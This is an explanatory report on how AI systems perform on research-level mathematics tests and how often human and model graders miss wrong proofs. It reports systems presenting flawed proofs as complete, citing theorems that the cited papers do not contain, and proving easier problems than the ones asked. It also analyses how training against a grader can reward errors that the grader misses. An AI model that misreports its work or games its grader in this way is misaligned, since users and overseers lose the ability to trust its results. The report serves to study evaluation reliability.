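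The organisers recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, and assigned two or three of them to each solution. The referees saw a randomly chosen animal name in place of the system's name. The editors then turned the referees' recommendations into a single verdict.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | No solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
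| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | 1 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and 7 of the 10 problems had at least one passing solution. The 12 solutions that needed minor revisions mostly had missing citations, odd notation or poor explanations. The editors rarely mentioned a mathematical error when giving their reasons for these 12, so few solutions seem to have passed with small mistakes that the referees had noticed.

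However, a proof could pass without fully answering the problem. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality about weighted sums holds. The people who posed it had proved the inequality only for values of p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and believed the full range would be very hard. ProofCouncil passed by proving it for different special values of p, including some that the referees considered new.

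Grading by a model gave better results on the same ten problems. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that their own system passed all ten under a criterion based on a model verifier. They caution that such results differ from expert validation.

The referees found fatal or serious flaws in 22 solutions (56%). In five of these, the system acknowledged, at least in part of the text, that it had not solved the problem. Such a failure takes little of a reader's time. The editors mention no such acknowledgement in their reasons for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and one of its five failures was a proof that it claimed was complete and unconditional.

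The four systems were given the same problems, so the batch also lets us compare weaker and stronger systems. Momus, the weakest, made some errors that were easy to spot. In Problem 4, which concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes, the first page of Momus's solution contained two false inequalities. Doubling all the lengths multiplies one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32, so neither inequality can hold at every scale. On two other problems, Momus tried to prove a false statement.

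In its attempt at problem 5, which asks whether a random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro applied a published theorem as though it held everywhere. The theorem holds "almost everywhere", meaning with negligible exceptions, and those exceptions were the central difficulty of the problem. The editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error, but all three referees caught it. They rated ProofCouncil's proof of the same result essentially flawless.

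ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 8 took even more work to judge. The key step relied on a "fact" that the system claimed to have found in the literature, but one of its sources proved only a special case and another was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They spent a long time looking for a way to fill the gap and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

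On the same problems, the stronger systems failed less often, and some of their failures were harder to recognise. One exception was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 4, which cited a theorem that was essentially the result it had to prove. All three referees noticed that the cited paper contained no such theorem. Momus's score may also understate what Gemini 3.1 Pro can do, because its team reported that technical faults had corrupted several runs.

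### The same failures in two batches

The mathematicians who wrote the first batch's questions commented on how the public models had failed. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* derives four kinds of failure from these comments. Most of these kinds also occur in the second batch.

| Kind of failure | Example from the first batch | Example from the second batch |
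|---|---|---|
| An invented or misquoted source | Lemmas that the model attributed to real authors but that do not exist (problem 5) | A theorem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed to a paper that does not contain it (problem 4) |
| An unsupported premise | A false statement that the model introduced as "a fundamental result" (problem 1) | The crucial step, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro left to "standard arguments" that do not suffice (problem 8) |
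| A different problem | A construction that used the very formula the question had ruled out (problem 3) | UCLA's proof of a weaker theorem than the one in the question (problem 4) |
| Local steps that may not fit together | A surface that the model smoothed near each corner without checking that the pieces matched (problem 8) | No clear case in the editors' reasons |

Mistakes about the literature were especially persistent. In all five of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failed solutions, and in ProofCouncil's failure on problem 8, a decisive step depended on a result that the cited work did not contain, that the model had misstated, or that it had not shown how to apply. An error in such a step is easy to miss because the surrounding argument can be correct and the reader may not have the cited paper at hand. On problem 8, for example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote at length about easy material and then covered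 the crucial step in one vague paragraph.

The taxonomy's experiment suggests that checking whether citations exist would not be enough to find the errors. Its author used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, to generate eight proofs for three questions from the first batch. All eight were wrong. Each relied on an important claim without justifying it, but none contained a confirmed fabricated citation. The author then searched the proofs for phrases such as "well-known" or "standard argument" and had a model examine each match. This exposed the unsupported claim in only four proofs. In the other four, Gemini had used no such phrase and had, for example, applied a real theorem where its conditions did not hold.

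Eight proofs by one small model cannot show how common each kind of failure is. The author suspected that stronger models would misapply theorems more often, because they can cite more real ones. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's error in problem 5 was of this kind. IMProofBench, by contrast, recorded invented references in well under 20% of responses, but its graders may have counted misused theorems as invalid logic instead.

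Systems have since become better at citing sources. In the second batch, referees flagged missing or incorrect citations in 9 of 10 solutions by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and 6 of 9 by ProofCouncil. In the third batch, they considered the citations adequate in 4 of 10 solutions by GPT-6 Astra and 7 of 10 by ProofCouncil, according to First Proof. These figures combine failures to credit earlier authors, which are bad scholarship but leave the proof intact, with citations of theorems that do not exist, which can invalidate it.

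### The third batch and the penalty for wrong proofs

The third batch, in October 2026, tested five systems: GPT-6 Astra, a new version of ProofCouncil, Humanize, Siege (which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5) and MerLean (from a second academic team). First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists separate scores for correctness, exposition and the attribution of earlier work. On correctness alone, GPT-6 Astra solved 7 problems and ProofCouncil solved 9, and every problem had at least one correct solution. Humanize, the only system built on an open-weight model (Kimi K3), solved none, and all of its submissions contained major errors.

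First Proof describes ProofCouncil's score of nine as two higher than in the second batch, which implies a score of seven in that batch. But the editors passed only six of its solutions then, and it had no solution to problem 6 because of a series of errors on OpenAI's servers. First Proof therefore seems to count problem 6 as solved. The editors had said that ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did and ProofCouncil did at least as well as that model on every other problem.

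The new penalty for wrong proofs changes what a system should submit. Suppose that a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong proof costs w points and a blank page earns nothing. A system that gives its proof a probability p of being correct should submit it if

p > w / (1 + w)

A system should submit every proof if there is no penalty for wrong ones, but only proofs that are more likely right than wrong if it loses 1 point for each wrong proof. The scoring rule rewards a system for identifying its weak proofs.

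ProofCouncil's second-batch results illustrate the effect. The system submitted six correct solutions and three flawed ones. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) report in *ProofCouncil* that the system's internal critic rejected one of the correct solutions, for problem 3, and accepted one of the flawed ones, for problem 8. If the critic judged the other seven correctly, withholding everything it rejected would have left five correct solutions and one flawed one. With a penalty of 1 point per flawed solution, the system's score would have risen from 3 to 4, while the number of solved problems fell from 6 to 5. Referees would have found one flawed solution instead of three, even though the system's mathematics was the same.

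A proof that a system withholds cannot mislead a user, but an evaluator who wants to know how often the system goes wrong has to count withheld attempts separately. In its key findings, First Proof reports the number of solved problems, but not how many of the failures were wrong proofs and how many were withheld attempts. It assessed citations in ten solutions by GPT-6 Astra, so that model's three failures were probably wrong proofs that it submitted despite the penalty. ProofCouncil's one failure could have been a wrong proof or a withheld attempt.

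### Why the three batches do not form a trend

The three batches used different kinds of tests, so the rise in their best results, from 5 to 6 to 9 out of 10, may not reflect steady progress.

| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Human help | Possible, not verified | None | None |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Four verdicts | Separate scores, with a penalty for wrong proofs |
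| Best result | 5, by OpenAI's own estimate | 6 | 9 |

The problems also changed, and the organisers chose them partly by testing current models. Before the first batch, they tried about 20 questions on these models to find the limit of what they could solve. Before the second, the authors tried their problems on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and none solved any of the ten in the final set. Screening like this could keep the score flat from batch to batch even while the models improved.

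A batch can also be easier because its problems are close to published work. In the second batch, three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a related question. He had estimated that someone who did not know that proof might need years to solve the problem.

Chance also affects the scores, because each batch has only ten problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved 5 problems in the second batch and GPT-6 Astra solved 7 in the third. If both models had a 60% chance of solving each problem, the newer one would still solve at least two more than the older one about a quarter of the time.

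Some comparisons within a batch are more informative. ProofCouncil solved six of the nine second-batch problems that it and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both attempted, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four. ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The two systems rely mainly on the same model, so ProofCouncil's extra rounds of criticism and revision probably explain some of the difference in results. But with only nine problems, the difference could also be due to chance.

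### What a fall in the errors found can show

The number of errors experts find depends partly on how closely they read, which may have affected the results of ProofCouncil's other test. Schmitt and colleagues also ran the system on 30 open problems and asked the mathematicians who had proposed them for feedback. Of the 21 who replied, five judged the solution complete, and two considered it promising but had not fully verified it. Eight found useful partial progress, and four found no errors but little progress. Two said the system had solved an easier problem than theirs. None reported a false proof of the stated problem.

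That is a much better record than in First Proof's second batch, where referees found serious flaws in two of the proofs that the system had presented as solutions and in one attempt it had presented as partial. But at most nine of the outputs on the open problems claimed a full solution (the five complete ones, the two promising ones and the two that answered an easier question). If each such claim had a one-in-five chance of being false, all nine would still be true about 13% of the time. The proposers were also giving feedback on problems whose answers they did not know, whereas First Proof's referees had a formal duty to judge correctness, and each problem's authors had already proved the result.

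The same uncertainty applies to the comparison between ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. If the two batches were equally difficult, referees rejected no correct proofs and Astra left no page blank, then referees found fatal errors in 50% of the older model's solutions and 30% of the newer one's. If they also caught 90% of the wrong proofs both times, the error rate fell from 56% to 33%. If the error rate instead stayed at 56%, their detection rate fell from 90% to 54%, and undetected errors rose from about 6 to 26 in every 100 solutions.

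A drop of that size within four months seems unlikely for specialists reading in their own field, so Astra probably did make fewer errors if the problems were equally hard. A smaller drop is possible. In the third batch, 30 referees had up to 50 solutions to read instead of 39, and the human proofs were up to 12 pages long instead of 8. In the second batch, one referee rated the UCLA system's proof for problem 6 essentially flawless but warned that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that it was hard to verify line by line. The referees' main meeting lasted two days, although such work usually takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

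## How many wrong proofs do human and machine graders accept?

The share of mistakes a grader catches depends partly on who made them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Variation in Verification* (2025) with GPT-4o and fourteen open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem. Each also judged whether a sample of solutions by all fifteen models were correct, without seeing the answer key. The mathematical part of the study used 2,347 problems, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions.

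### Are stronger models' errors harder to catch?

One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. As the models writing the solutions improved, nearly all the graders caught a smaller share of the wrong solutions and accepted only a slightly larger share of the correct ones.

Strong models tend to fail on hard problems, which could by itself make their errors harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by using only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the 68% and the 17% refer to the same problems. For each problem they drew one wrong solution per generator, then repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. The decline also appeared with a larger grader (235 billion parameters), with two other sets of grading instructions, and with graders that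 reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

The control leaves some other explanations open. Alibaba developed both Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, so the grader may have missed errors it would have made itself. But GPT-4o, which has a different developer from the open models, also caught far fewer errors by the stronger generators.

Faulty answer keys could also contribute, because a grader that accepts a correct solution is counted as missing an error when the key is wrong. The control does not remove problems with faulty keys, since almost all generators are marked wrong on them. However, faulty keys could explain the whole drop from 68% to 17% only if about three-quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors were correct solutions, which seems far too many.

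Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak models make errors that are easy to see. For example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. It correctly wrote that the sum is odd if exactly one of the numbers is 2, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. The correct probability is 13/18. A grader could reject this solution by noticing the contradiction. When a stronger model overlooks a case, the rest of its argument is more often consistent with the mistake.

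To check this explanation, they had another model search 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, elementary mistakes and missing answers. These surface errors were rarer in wrong solutions from better generators, as one would expect if developers remove conspicuous errors first. Their decline could explain the lower detection rate even if no model had learned to write what graders approve of.

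Qwen2.5-72B missed 32% of the weaker model's errors and 83% of the stronger model's, a share 2.6 times as large. If the weaker model got half the problems wrong, the stronger one would leave fewer undetected errors as long as it got less than 19% wrong.

Stronger models usually kept some, but not all, of their accuracy advantage when only the solutions a grader accepted were counted. On 181 problems that the models solved 70% to 80% of the time, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. Among the solutions that GPT-4o accepted, Gemma2-27B's lead was 2.5 points. Across whole sets of problems, keeping only accepted solutions usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model.

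This study judged solutions by their final answers, so a bad argument that reached the right number counted as correct. The models that wrote the solutions are also far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence on full proofs by current systems is First Proof's second batch, where some of the stronger systems' failures were harder to recognise.

### How much do human graders miss?

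Studies of proof grading rarely measure how many errors human experts miss, because the experts' verdicts usually define which proofs are wrong. If an expert misses an error and a model grader finds it, the study records a false rejection by the model.

Suppose 30 of 100 proofs are wrong. Experts catch 27 of them, a model grader catches all 30, and neither rejects a correct proof. A study that treats the experts' grades as correct would count 73 proofs as valid and report that the model wrongly rejected 3 of them, or 4%, although the model made no mistakes. This may happen in practice. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, suggest that their automatic grader can pick up details that human graders might overlook.

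Experts also have limited time. For *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 people with doctoral-level training to grade more than 1,300 model-written proofs at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. The work took over 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 minutes per proof. Two experts graded each problem where possible, so each may have spent only half that time on a proof. A third expert settled disagreements.

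A referee can take some steps of a human proof on trust, because an author who explains the hard part well has probably understood the routine parts too. This is less safe with a model-written proof because, as Tao observed, good writing is no longer a sign of good mathematics. The referee then has to check every step, which takes longer and leaves more chances to miss an error.

Disagreement between graders gives some idea of how uncertain their verdicts are. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, five experts with olympiad or Putnam experience graded 435 proofs on a scale from 0 to 7, and 41% of the proofs were graded by more than one expert. Their scores for these proofs were within one point of each other in 87.5% of cases and differed by at least two points in the rest, even though the experts had trained together and used a marking scheme written for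 each problem.

A one-point difference between experts can also matter. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested model graders on these proofs and counted only a score of 7 as correct. If one expert gives a proof 6 and another gives it 7, whether a model is wrong to accept the proof depends on which expert's score is used.

Graders seem to disagree more about research proofs. FirstProofGradingBench, a test for graders built from First Proof's second batch, excludes one of the four systems and keeps only solutions on which the referees agreed. This leaves 16 of the 39 solutions. The other three systems submitted 29 or 30 solutions, so if there was no other filter, the referees disagreed on 13 or 14 of them, nearly half. Some of these disagreements may have been minor, such as between "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions".

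The remaining 16 solutions give a more reliable standard for testing a model grader, but they are probably the easiest to judge. A grader that does well on them could do much worse on the solutions the referees disagreed on.

### Two error rates for each model grader

Models can compare a final answer with a key very accurately. When Luong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro this task, it accepted 1 of 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 525 right ones. Some model graders are less accurate, even on problems with short answers. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a model that accepted 33.6% of the wrong solutions to problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones.

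Full proofs are harder to grade. The table shows results for eight graders from two tests, QEDBench and VerifierBench. In QEDBench, five models attempted 272 problems in ten subjects. Experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, which gives about 920 valid proofs and 440 invalid ones. VerifierBench consists of the 888 undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs that experts annotated for Kong and colleagues. The last column shows how many of every 100 accepted proofs would be wrong if half of all the proofs were wrong, so a grader that accepted everything would score 50.

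| Grader | Test | Wrong proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Wrong proofs per 100 accepted, if half are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | QEDBench | 38% | 9% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | QEDBench | 40% | 12% | 31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | QEDBench | 75% | 2% | 43 |
| GPT-5.5 | VerifierBench | 27% | 21% | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | VerifierBench | 29% | 22% | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | VerifierBench | 35% | 33% | 34 |
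| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | VerifierBench | 51% | 6% | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | VerifierBench | 62% | 4% | 39 |

Gonzalez and colleagues report a false-rejection rate of 12.3% for DeepSeek-V3, the highest of their seven graders. The table's rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from their pass rates (74.1% and 90.2%) with the formula for imperfect graders, which also reproduces DeepSeek-V3's reported pass rate of 72.2%.

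All eight graders accepted more than a quarter of the wrong proofs, and those that rejected few valid proofs accepted the most wrong ones. Graders with similar overall accuracy can differ widely in how many wrong proofs they accept. On VerifierBench, GPT-5.2 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on valid proofs and on wrong proofs) of 66% and Claude Opus 4.8 had 67%, but GPT-5.2 accepted 35% of the wrong proofs while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62%.

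A pass rate close to the experts' can be equally misleading. Gonzalez and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as the grader best aligned with the human pass rate, because it passed 72.2% of the proofs and the experts passed 67.7%. However, out of every 100 proofs, it accepted about 13 that the experts had failed and rejected about 8 that they had passed. These mistakes mostly cancelled out in the pass rate, but a user relying on a single verdict could still have been misled by either kind.

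The figures for both tests probably overstate how often graders accept fatally flawed proofs from an ordinary sample. In QEDBench, a proof with one small, isolated mistake scores 0.75, below the pass mark of 0.9, so some accepted "wrong" proofs may contain only errors that an expert could easily repair. For VerifierBench, Kong and colleagues had the model Intern-S2-Preview-35B check each proof several times and selected plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. This removed proofs with errors that the model consistently detected.

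In another respect, the rates make the graders look better than they are, because a grader can reject a wrong proof over a supposed error in a sound step and miss the real one. Kong and colleagues therefore had a separate model compare each grader's explanation with the experts' analysis. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the wrong proofs, but it rejected only 55% with an explanation that matched the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections thus came with an inadequate explanation. Anyone who relied on such an explanation to repair a proof might fix the wrong step.

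### Different tests give different rates

A detection rate from one test may not apply to another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* had models judge 247 valid proofs and 53 flawed ones. DeepSeek-Reasoner accepted 28 of the flawed proofs (53%), and o4-mini accepted 40%. Gemini 3.1 accepted none, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview accepted about half of the wrong proofs in VerifierBench.

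False rejections also varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 valid proofs in the stress test but only 12% in QEDBench. GPT-5.2 rejected 12% in the stress test and 33% in VerifierBench. Across all the models in the stress test, false rejections far outnumbered false acceptances, whereas the usual complaint is that model graders are too lenient. But the totals overstate the contrast, because the test had nearly five times as many valid proofs as flawed ones.

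Proofs in this test follow a lightly formal style, which makes individual steps easier to follow than in ordinary mathematical prose, where a grader has to decide which omissions are acceptable. That may explain Gemini's perfect record, but the sample is also small. A grader that misses 5% of such errors on average would still catch all 53 about one time in fifteen.

Other tests also have too few invalid proofs to measure a grader's detection rate precisely. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* uses 59 invalid and 35 valid proofs. If a grader caught 80% of the invalid ones, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 68% and 88%. On a test with only 10 invalid proofs, a grader that misses a quarter of invalid proofs on average would still have a 6% chance of catching all 10.

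### How instructions and reference solutions change the rates

Naik and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models as graders on three collections of olympiad proofs that experts had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The larger models did better mainly by catching more flawed proofs. The smaller models accepted a larger share of these, by 13.3 percentage points on average, but the two groups' false-rejection rates differed by only about one point.

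The choice of instructions could matter even more than the choice of model. A prompt that told graders to check every step strictly brought false acceptances close to zero for most of them, but it also made them reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

Naik and colleagues examined flawed proofs that the open model GPT-OSS-120B had accepted and found two recurring failures. Sometimes the grader repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and called it valid. Other times it filled in a missing argument itself and accepted the proof without mentioning the gap. A knowledgeable human reader can make the second mistake too, because someone who knows why a claim is true may not notice that the proof doesn't establish it.

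To test whether the model could find these errors, the researchers searched for better prompts. They took 140 wrong proofs, had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each, and refined a set of twelve prompts until the grader found nearly all the errors (137 of 140) with at least one of them. With the strictest prompt alone, it found only 108. One of the most useful prompts made use of the model's habit of filling gaps by telling it to repair the proof, then reject the proof if the repair was not trivial.

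These figures are optimistic because the search used the same 140 proofs. Some of the prompts also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. For practical use, the team combined twelve readings of each proof and accepted it if at least eight found it correct. On the 435 proofs graded for *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation*, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

Kong and colleagues use a stricter rule in their own grading system, which reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. In a single reading, Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepts 61% of the wrong proofs in VerifierBench and rejects 5% of the valid ones. If its mistakes were independent across eight readings, it would accept only 2% of the wrong proofs but reject 32% of the valid ones. Mistakes by the same model are unlikely to be independent, so in practice the rule would probably catch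 fewer wrong proofs and reject fewer valid ones. Kong and colleagues trained the model on about 2,000 expert annotations, plus valid proofs made by repairing flawed ones, before using it in this way.

Graders do better when they have a correct solution to compare with. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation* tested six models with and without a reference solution and a marking scheme. With neither, every model scored the proofs too generously on average. OpenAI's o3 gave 0.9 points more than the experts on the 7-point scale, and DeepSeek-R1 gave 2.6 points more. With both documents, o3's average almost exactly matched the experts'. DeepSeek-R1 did best with the marking scheme alone, when it gave 0.4 points more than the experts.

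Some of this improvement comes from giving the model the same marking scheme the experts used. But the result still matters for research mathematics, where there may be no reference solution. An evaluator cannot assume that a model grader that does well with a reference solution will do equally well on an open problem.

More detailed grading instructions alone may not help much. In QEDBench, GPT-5.2 Pro graded the same proofs with a general rubric and with a stricter one tied to the course material. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the general rubric and 0.67 under the stricter one. Asking for a simple pass or fail did not remove the graders' leniency either.

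Presentation also seems to affect some graders. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not. The correlations are weak (0.17 and 0.16), so typesetting would account for only about 3% of the variation in scores. They could also partly reflect real differences between the proofs.

### Why high correlation can hide false acceptances

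Developers often validate a grader by checking how well its scores correlate with human scores. Luong and colleagues built ProofAutoGrader from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reference solution and grading guidelines, and used it to score 840 solutions by 14 models. The average scores it gave the models had a correlation of 0.96 with the experts' averages on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems that Google DeepMind had developed for the olympiad, the correlation was 0.87.

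Models grading individual proofs did much worse. Luong and colleagues also assembled 1,000 solutions in four roughly equal groups (correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect) and asked models to assign each solution to its group without reference material. The best model, o3, classified 54.0% of the solutions correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 44.3% correctly. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

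The missing reference solutions and averaging each explain part of the difference. If a grader's score for a single proof is typically off by 2 points in either direction, the average over 30 proofs will be off by about 0.4 points, provided the errors are independent. Averaging does not remove errors in the same direction, such as a tendency to accept wrong proofs, but a shared shift of this kind does not affect the correlation.

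The next table shows two imaginary graders that never reject a correct proof. One catches half of each model's wrong proofs. The other catches 90% of the weakest model's wrong proofs but only 10% of the strongest model's.

| Proofs that are correct | Pass rate if the grader catches half of all errors | Detection rate of the other grader | Pass rate from the other grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 90% | 19% |
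| 30% | 65% | 70% | 51% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 70% | 85% | 30% | 91% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% | 99% |

The grader with a constant detection rate has a correlation of exactly 1 with the truth, even though it accepts half of all wrong proofs. The other grader also ranks the models perfectly, and its correlation is still 0.97, so nobody could tell from the correlation that its detection rate fell from 90% to 10%. A correlation like 0.96 is therefore good evidence that a grader can rank models of very different ability, but it is weak evidence about how many wrong proofs the grader accepts and almost no evidence about whether stronger models' errors are harder to catch.

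Luong and colleagues found that ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed high-level logical errors or graded correct but unconventional solutions too harshly. They recommend using it alongside human checks.

A grader can accept many invalid proofs even when its scores correlate with experts' scores on individual proofs. In QEDBench, GPT-5.2 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' scores and differed from them by 0.13 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference was small even though GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the invalid proofs, because most proofs in the test were valid and most received high scores from both.

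### Do related models miss the same errors?

Zhou and colleagues found that graders often solve the problem themselves and compare their result with the one they are checking. In one case, GPT-4o rejected a correct answer of 1/3 because it had calculated 1/5. A grader that works this way can also accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the model that wrote it, which is more likely when the two models had similar training.

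Self-checking makes this worse. If a model reviews its proof and corrects every error it finds before submitting it, the remaining errors are the ones it missed, so a second review by the same model would probably miss many of them too. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports that when the same model wrote and checked proofs in early trials, even in separate calls, it often overlooked subtle flaws. The paper gives no measured error rates for this observation.

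*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares how models grade their own solutions, solutions from models in the same family, and solutions from models in other families. According to Zhou and colleagues, it found grading across families particularly effective. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation* likewise reports that its best grader, ProofGrader, makes more errors when grading proofs by the model it is built on.

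QEDBench, however, provides some evidence that graders show negligible favouritism towards proofs by models from their own family. After adjusting for the quality of each proof and the strictness of each grader, Gonzalez and colleagues found that graders scored these proofs between 0.014 lower and 0.033 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

But a model can miss errors in proofs by related models without favouring their work in general. If about a third of the proofs are invalid, and a related grader misses the errors in an extra 10% of those and scores each 0.5 too high, the average score rises by only about 0.016. That is within the range that Gonzalez and colleagues found, so their result doesn't rule out related models missing the same errors this often.

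The twelve prompts that Naik and colleagues tuned on GPT-OSS-120B also found 137 of the 140 errors when used with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. With Qwen3.5-35B, from a different developer, they found only 90. Models from one family may overlook errors for similar reasons and respond to the same corrections. The Qwen model may also have been worse at this task. The experiment cannot rule this out because it did not include prompts tuned on Qwen.

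A second grader helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. If two graders each accept 38% of wrong proofs and their mistakes are independent, about 14% of wrong proofs will get past both, compared with 38% if they miss exactly the same errors.

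## Does training a model to satisfy a grader make its mistakes harder to find?

Developers use graders to train models as well as to test them. When reinforcement learning rewards a model for output that the grader accepts, it also reinforces whatever produced the errors that the grader missed.

### How a reward for acceptance works

Suppose an accepted solution earns 1 point and a rejected one earns nothing. The model's average reward is its pass rate, which is 1 − ed if the grader never rejects a correct solution, where e is the error rate and d is the detection rate. Training can raise this reward by lowering either rate. A model with e = 0.40 and d = 0.90 passes 64% of the time, and halving either e or d raises that to 82%. But halving e reduces undetected errors from 4 to 2 in every 100 solutions, while halving d increases them to 22.

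Problem difficulty affects whether this training makes mistakes rarer or harder to find. If 30% of the model's attempts are wrong and the grader catches 90% of errors, 1,000 attempts produce 700 correct solutions and 30 undetected errors, so almost all the reward goes to correct work. If 95% of attempts are wrong, the same grader rewards 50 correct solutions and 95 undetected errors, so about two-thirds of the reward goes to wrong solutions. On a problem the model cannot solve, the only solutions rewarded are wrong ones that the grader misses.

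The detection rate will fall only if the accepted errors also have something in common that the model can learn, which they won't if the grader misses errors at random. If the grader tends to accept wrong proofs that dismiss the crucial step as a "standard argument", for example, training will make such proofs more common. This can happen even if the model has no intention to deceive and no internal representation of the proof as wrong.

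Different sources of reward let different errors through.

| Source of the reward | A wrong solution earns the reward if... | Effect on how the solution reads |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | the reader overlooks the error | favours whatever persuades readers |
| Model grader | the grader overlooks the error | favours whatever persuades that model, which may or may not persuade people |
| Answer key | the final answer is right anyway | none, so the text may become hard to follow |
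| Formal checker | the formal statement differs from the intended one | none, but every step has to verify |

Developers usually train language models on human approval indirectly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of outputs, developers train a "reward model" to predict those judgements, and the language model learns to score well with the reward model. The language model can therefore exploit people's mistakes as well as mistakes that only the reward model makes.

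### Selection has a similar effect without training

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and keep only the solutions that the grader accepts. In the example above, where the grader always catches 90% of the errors, 4% of the accepted solutions are wrong when e = 0.30 and 66% are wrong when e = 0.95.

Retrying makes a model more likely to get a solution accepted, but it doesn't make an accepted solution more likely to be correct. When 95% of attempts at a problem are wrong, a single attempt has a 14.5% chance of acceptance. If the model tries up to 30 times and stops at the first acceptance, it will present an accepted solution to about 99% of such problems, and about two-thirds of those solutions will still be wrong.

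Selection also changes the kind of error that a later reader sees. Suppose 760 of the 950 wrong solutions have obvious errors, all of which the grader catches, and the other 190 have subtle errors, half of which it catches. The grader then catches 90% of the wrong solutions, and the 95 that remain all have subtle errors, compared with one in five before selection. A second grader with the same abilities would catch only about half of those 95, even if its mistakes were independent of the first grader's. The remaining errors are therefore harder to find, although neither the model nor the graders have changed.

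### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's research system Aletheia shows how large this effect can be on real problems. Aletheia is built on the model Gemini Deep Think and includes a verifier that checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*) ran it on the 700 problems then marked as open in Thomas Bloom's online database of Erdős problems, and it returned 212 solutions as potentially correct.

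Mathematicians then graded these solutions. They marked 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, and reached a verdict on the other 200.

| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two-thirds of the solutions that survived the system's own checks were therefore wrong. The checks stopped at most 78% of the wrong responses. This figure assumes that all 488 responses the system held back were wrong, which would make 625 of the 688 responses with a clear verdict wrong. If any of the 488 were correct, the true figure would be lower. Even a detection rate of 78%, which is better than most of the model graders in the previous section achieved on hard proofs, would have left a set of mostly wrong solutions.

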